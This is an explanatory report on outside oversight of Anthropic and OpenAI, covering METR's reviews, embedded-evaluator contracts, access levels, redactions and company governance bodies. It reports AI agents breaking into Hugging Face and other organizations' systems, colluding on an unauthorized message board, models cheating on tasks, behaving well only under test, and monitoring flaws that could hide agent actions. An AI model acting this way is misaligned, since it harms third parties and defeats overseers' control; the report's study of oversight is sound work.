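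METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several flaws in this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who put the chance at 40% had to tick the same box as somebody who thought it impossible. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input into deciding whether a higher danger level applied, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Only people whose answers pointed to higher risk got a follow-up message. METR had no particular reason to think that these messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

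METR showed that the published summary claimed too much by comparing it with the survey's questions and answers, without repeating the survey. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating research in a key field.

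METR's own tests also mattered in an earlier review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts. When METR ran the model on a set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs, a figure that a reviewer who only read documents would not have had.

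METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion while disputing much of the case for it. This could mean that the risk really was low, as Opus 4.6's weeks and months of public use without a major incident suggest. It could also mean that a reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill hesitates to reject its main claim. METR's blunt criticism of the survey and its statement that Anthropic's comments did not change its conclusions are evidence against this second explanation. But none of these reviews would have halted a profitable launch, which would be a much harder test of independence.

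METR had access to very different amounts of information for its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than a complaint about a questionnaire, because a company's safety rules depend on thresholds. Greater access may have made the disagreement possible, but the models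 had also become more capable, which would make a crossed threshold more likely, whoever reviewed them.

METR's staff have also tested safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, also found new vulnerabilities. A company arguing in writing that its monitoring works would be unlikely to mention weaknesses it had not yet found.

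### Outside accounts of incidents

After an AI system has done damage, outsiders can re-analyse the records of what it did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August.

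The accounts agree that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, which might suggest that they wanted the answers. On METR's reading, they seemed to want mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. The difference matters because locking away the answers would not stop agents that are studying the scorer.

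OpenAI reports that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup that ChatGPT's customers use. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the transcripts of the July attack. They would have to run the agents again under both setups. They would also need the starting rate, because a hundredth of a high rate can still be a problem when millions of people use the product.

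Preparing records for an outsider can itself expose mistakes. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The company might have found the missing set anyway, but having to hand over a complete record gave it a reason to look.

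### Who pays the evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. It first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

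Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement. Anthropic's announcement of that agreement said they also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products for Accenture's clients. So, regardless of any fee for the evaluation, harsh findings about Claude could damage a product that Accenture helps to sell.

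On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that frontier developers not own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment depend on what the evaluator finds.

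Accenture's position appears to conflict with the condition about other business. The condition about payment is easier to meet and may be too lenient, because the letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. The Gujarat audits suggest that a flat fee protects an evaluator's judgement only if the developer cannot easily hire a different evaluator next time.

Anthropic replies that it will pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators may see, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic will use other evaluators,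 and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which should make Accenture less dependent on any single developer.

The argument from urgency has some force, because no pooled fund was ready to pay for the work, and waiting for one would have left Anthropic with fewer outsiders working inside the company while its models improved. But while urgency explains why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose one with which it already had a large commercial relationship.

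METR, by contrast, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, and in September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor with a stake in a developer might prefer gentle reviews, but one who is frightened of AI might just as easily prefer alarming ones. The letter's conditions concern ties to developers and do not address the pressure toward alarming reviews.

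Donations also do not change who picks the evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Even with independent funding, METR needs a developer's consent to see confidential information.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
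| Ordinary audit in Gujarat | The factory | The factory | Nobody routinely |
| Audit under the experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Engineers, at a random sample of factories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled arrangement |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | No settled arrangement |

The pooled fund that Anthropic favours would reproduce only the payment part of the Gujarat reform. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose their own evaluators, a strict evaluator could still lose work to a lenient one. Random assignment would prevent this, but it requires a pool of competent evaluators, and for some risks there may be only two or three. Back-checks are more practical in the meantime. A second evaluator could repeat a few tests, chosen at random after the first had finished, and a fund could pay for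 this even if developers still chose the main evaluator. The first evaluator would then know that a falsified or careless result might be discovered.

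## External access: what outsiders may see and publish

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator cannot repeat a safety test without the model that the developer tested. Suppose a university wants to rerun the hypothetical bioweapons trial with a hundred volunteers in each group. If it can use only the public version of the model, which refuses most biology questions, a low score could reflect either the model's limited knowledge or its refusals. The university also needs the original instructions and scoring rules, or it will be running a different test. The developer holds all of these and can prevent replication by withholding them.

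Access has five parts: the model, information about how the company trained and safeguarded it, conversations with staff, time, and the *publication right*, an evaluator's right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. Developers often grant some of these freely but restrict others, so outsiders learn little from a promise of "deep access" until the developer specifies the terms.

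### The five parts of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. *Black-box* access lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own examples. *White-box* access lets them examine and alter everything that happens inside the model.

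Deeper access can expose dangers that black-box testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If the answer is short and the evaluator knows what to look for, one query may be enough to reveal the 1-in-10,000 probability. Fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge that the model has learned to withhold.

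But black-box access is often enough if the developer supplies the right version of the model. For the bioweapons trial, the university would mainly need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, with the filters on questions and answers switched off. An outsider who has to use the commercial product, with its refusals and limits on the number of questions, is much worse off.

Information about the model helps evaluators decide where to look and how to interpret what they see. They might want to know which dangerous topics were in the training data, how the filters work, or what the company's own tests found. Companies can share such information in very little detail. In one case that Charnock and colleagues mention, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's results did not contradict the company's internal ones. That is better than nothing, but METR could not check the assurance without seeing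 the internal results.

Staff can tell outsiders things that nobody thought to write down. "They help you find your blind spots," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators requesting documents rely on their guess about which ones exist, and a short conversation with an engineer can improve that guess.

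Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. Apollo Research, a non-governmental group that tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers.

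The right to publish is separate from access, as METR's work on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In June METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and the company's answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it, but they could not know whether METR would have written something different without that condition.

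### Access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the model, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without refusal training | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
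| AL2 | Grey-box access, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box access | Full internal reports, test transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL2 for a model with much greater abilities. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result. They think frontier developers could clearly provide AL2 today, since companies have already provided most of its elements at least once. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

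The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to having independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. After release, they must also give enough external evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models, including the chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

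The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without listing everything that this includes. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, based on what companies had disclosed, which may differ from what those companies provide. A minimum that depends on accepted practice is also somewhat circular, because if all companies give little access, the standard will be low. The fixed period of 20 business days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, is harder to weaken. The week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a quarter of that period.

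The three levels don't include rules about talking to staff or publishing conclusions, which became the most contested terms in the autumn of 2026.

### Two arrangements in 2026

Anthropic promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made the same promise. Each company then had to turn a short public pledge into a contract.

Apart from its arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic's main arrangement is with METR. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. It cannot veto what they publish, but it can redact information in a few narrow categories. For experiments on unreleased models, METR ideally wants access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

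OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour.

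Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms, which makes them the easiest to compare with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Employee-level access | Information in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring data | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
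| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's pilots allow more time than earlier evaluations did. Six weeks is about 30 business days and four months is more than 80, while in January Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20. The extra time is somewhat less generous than it looks, because reviewing a company's testing and training takes more work than testing one model before launch.

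The scope is much narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the group can ask for more access as it works, but that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce researchers, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

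Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internal workings, which sounds more like white-box access than anything in the other announcements. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work could still make the models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone who wants an independent check.

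### Redactions and the right to mention them

An evaluator who accepts redactions can still protect readers if it is free to tell them when something important is missing. METR and Redwood Research did not have that freedom when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

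The November agreements are better. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

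Evaluators' right to mention redactions matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of every 100 assessments, and the company redacts 16 of those findings. The other 80 assessments find nothing serious, but the company redacts harmless trade secrets from 24 of them. If evaluators cannot mention redactions, readers see 96 reports that show no serious problem, and 16 of those (17%) hide one. A reassuring report therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to 17%.

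Now suppose that evaluators must say whether the company redacted anything. Readers can then trust the 56 reports that have no serious problem and no redactions. The other 40 carry a notice, and 16 of them (40%) conceal something serious, so readers know which reports to worry about. The company also has a reason to redact fewer trade secrets, because every notice makes people suspicious. Readers learn even more if the evaluator can say that a redaction affected its conclusions. METR did roughly this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything further that was important to the report's conclusions.

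The example depends on evaluators having seen the problem. A notice about redactions doesn't help with records that the company never showed them, so Transluce's promise to list refused requests also matters.

Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even alarming ones. This is a large gap, because a model can do damage inside a company, or escape from a test, well before any customer uses it. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

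### What staff tell the assessors

Apollo Research can speak only with staff OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

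There is a reasonable case for asking the company to confirm such statements, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's project and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a published accusation. But the company could have had a chance to reply without the power to keep unconfirmed statements out of the report.

The rules make decision capture particularly hard to detect. If an executive overrules a safety team in a meeting, the only evidence may be the memories of the people in the room. An employee who wants to describe that meeting to Apollo has to tell OpenAI first, and few people with a grievance would want to do that. At Morton Thiokol, an outsider limited to approved staff might have interviewed the four managers who made the final review and never met Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch.

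### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics immediately said that the pilots fell short of Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors could read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and she thought that only two of the four groups could talk to employees. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

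Some of these critics have their own quarrels with the company, and the parent organization of Mother Jones has sued it. The charge doesn't depend on them, though, because Transluce, which negotiated its terms of access and has every reason to present them well, says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the pilots as a beginning, and the company has linked them to its commitments under September's White House accord. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

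OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, though it may still do so. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should show whether the company is moving in that direction. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to last about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI drops the access to information about release decisions, outsiders will learn something about its intentions. The present pilots are still worth having, because OpenAI chose four capable groups and let them describe the restrictions placed on them when no law required it to. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, though he argues that they break the promise.

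### Researchers without a contract

Most people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use an ordinary account, and the terms of service may forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that researchers might avoid such work for fear of losing their accounts or being sued.

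Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the usual rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for that work. The technical safe harbor is harder to run, because a company can't tell from a request for bomb-making instructions whether the sender is a researcher or someone who wants to build a bomb. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that people who lost their accounts could appeal to an independent reviewer.

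US law gives outside researchers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test for racial bias or bad medical advice, and it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that many of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban.

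The EU Code goes further. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against external evaluators who test a released model and publish what they find, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or endangering the public. Evaluators must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This is close to the 2024 proposal, with a publication right added. However, it seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so the company may still be able to retaliate against a graduate student with an ordinary account.

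### The security case for limits

Developers have real secrets to protect. Evaluators who can see a model's log-probabilities can work out details of its size and design. Those who test its filters may learn how to get past them, and a leaked method would help criminals as well as competitors. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also note that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and CNA reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals.

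If a developer with 3,000 employees gives six outside evaluators the same access as its staff, the number of people who could leak its secrets rises by only 0.2%. An evaluator may be a bigger risk than an average employee, since she might visit a competitor next month and owns no shares in the company. But employees also leave for competitors, and an evaluation group that leaked one client's secrets would probably never get another client.

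Companies can reduce the risk without hiding much from evaluators. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, the researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. They could still read internal code and documentation, and they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues suggest other precautions from older industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and limiting each person's access to what the task requires. OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably address the worry about rivals.

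A small developer might struggle to find the staff time for these precautions, but lack of staff time is a weak excuse for a company the size of OpenAI.

The security case for a short delay before publication is also strong. It would be reckless to publish a way to evade OpenAI's monitoring before the company had fixed the flaw, particularly because the agents themselves might read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. The case for delay weakens once the problem is fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their summary in October.

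Some of OpenAI's restrictions have little to do with security. An evaluator who writes that a redaction weakened her conclusions reveals nothing that would help someone steal OpenAI's technology, so the summer ban on mentioning redactions protected the company's reputation more than its technology. The same is largely true of the rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to an unapproved employee. If Apollo's staff can be trusted to read an unreleased model's training data, they can probably be trusted to discuss the model with employees. A ban on all results about internal-only models is harder to judge, because even a capability score might show a competitor how far ahead OpenAI is. But OpenAI could redact the score and still let Transluce publish its conclusion about safety.

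### Publishing without the power to stop a release

Access can fail at the last moment even for a government evaluator. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then said it had fixed a problem with them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. More time or a working copy of that configuration would have let AISI test it properly. If AISI had then found another flaw, it could have warned OpenAI but had no legal power to delay the launch.

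Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. METR can publish a harsh review of Anthropic without permission, but Anthropic can still release the model the same day. The review might embarrass the company or alert a regulator, which gives executives some reason to listen. In the formula, however, access mostly raises r, which adds little protection when d is low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety processes and governance, not a replacement for them.

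None of OpenAI's four pilots is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety rules when it makes a decision. Transluce's proposed follow-up would come closest, because it would cover how test results influence releases. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to a board that, unlike any outside evaluator, has authority over those executives.

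## Boards and trusts with power over company decisions

A company's directors can cancel a launch because they appoint the chief executive and can overrule or replace her. But directors ordinarily answer to stockholders, who usually want the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up an additional body to make directors accountable for more than profit.

### Three powers

Appointing directors, receiving safety information, and stopping a particular release are separate powers, and a board or trust can have any one of them without the others. Descriptions of these bodies often conflate the three.

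The power to appoint directors is slow to take effect. To stop a release three weeks away, a trust would have to replace some directors and persuade the new ones to overrule the chief executive in that time. Its main influence comes earlier, when it chooses directors who might say no. A body that only receives information can object, but the executives can proceed anyway. The power to stop a release is useless to people who never hear of the danger. NASA's launch director could have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody told him that the engineers had objected.

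### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said this legal form was not enough because it allows directors to weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a *governance trust*, a body that can appoint or remove some of the company's directors but has no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and exists mainly to elect directors.

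The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026). Two founding trustees left when Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026. The only original trustee who remained was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health.

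*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust's share of the board grew in stages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post based on company charters from the State of Delaware, reports that the last stage would begin in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had reportedly raised more than twice that amount by November 2024, so the trust could probably have appointed a majority of the board well before it did.

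In April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The other three were Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had appointed Liddell, but the trust's appointees could hold four of the seven seats only if he was one of them. Narasimhan's background may be the most relevant of the four, since drug company executives regularly see expensive products dropped after bad trial results.

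The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. His departure left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won if the directors had voted in blocs, though directors do not necessarily do so. The trust had the right to appoint a majority throughout those months but did not use it.

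### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders therefore could not tell how secure the trust was. If a few large investors held enough votes, they could abolish the trust as soon as it opposed them.

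Loops later searched the company's charter and found no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A private voting agreement might also commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. On those matters, and in elections for the remaining directors, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a revised prospectus keeps this division of votes.

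Employees will get another special class of stock, which lets them vote on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing closely and concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust is fairly safe from impatient investors but not from the people whose decisions it is meant to check. If enough founders leave, their special share will lapse, and so will the employees' special shares. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

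According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of a CTV News report, the trust chooses three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and other stockholders, led by the founders, choose three. The trust's majority depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates but can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

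*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by The Standard, explains how a founder can sit on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a co-founder sit on a committee that can reject the trust's choice for the seventh, deciding board seat. The founders can't install their own candidate either, so the seventh director will probably be someone both sides can accept. That may produce a sensible director, but it gives the trust less power than an outright majority would.

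### What the trust can do about a release

The trust has no direct power to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies trustees authority over daily management and strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can dismiss Dario Amodei only by choosing directors who will. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with being able to stop company decisions, but the prospectus supports this only indirectly, in that directors chosen by the trust could vote to stop them.

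Anthropic must notify trustees before certain major actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. That gave trustees a chance to object, but management made the decision. The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell.

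Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's plan partly supports him, because the company expected the board to make the consequential decisions and the trust to focus on long-range issues. The trust's success therefore depends on whether its directors would hold back a profitable model, and there is no public case of them doing so.

### A trustee who joined the company

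Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. Later that year he left the trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor by its normal process.

Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company in the hope of a job, and he was clearly qualified for this one. But the rule against trustees having a financial stake in Anthropic covers only what they own while they serve. A trustee who thinks he might soon work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and the job may be worth more to him than a modest block of shares.

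The move also complicates the trust's earlier choices, because Cuéllar was a trustee when the trust appointed Narasimhan, who helps oversee the management team that Cuéllar then joined. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for, say, two years after they leave the trust would remove most of the problem. The company would lose some good recruits, and the ban might put off a few candidates for trustee, but that seems worth accepting to protect the independence on which the trust's value depends. OpenAI already applies cooling-off periods to some outside evaluators, who have much less power over a company than trustees do.

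### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a business that the non-profit controlled. When it reorganized in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can remove them at any time. It also received about 26% of the Group's stock.

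The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged OpenAI's plan but let it proceed after the company gave them a series of commitments. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

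This last power goes well beyond anything Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI's executives can reject the advice of the company's internal safety advisers, but the committee can overrule the executives. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board. He is not a member of the Group's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

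| Body | Appoints directors | Receives safety information | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | A majority, with a condition on one seat | Notice of certain major actions | No |
| Anthropic's board | No general power over the trust's seats | Yes, including through a safety and risk committee | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | All the Group's directors | Yes, mainly through its committee | Through the committee, or by replacing directors |
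| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No | Yes | Yes |

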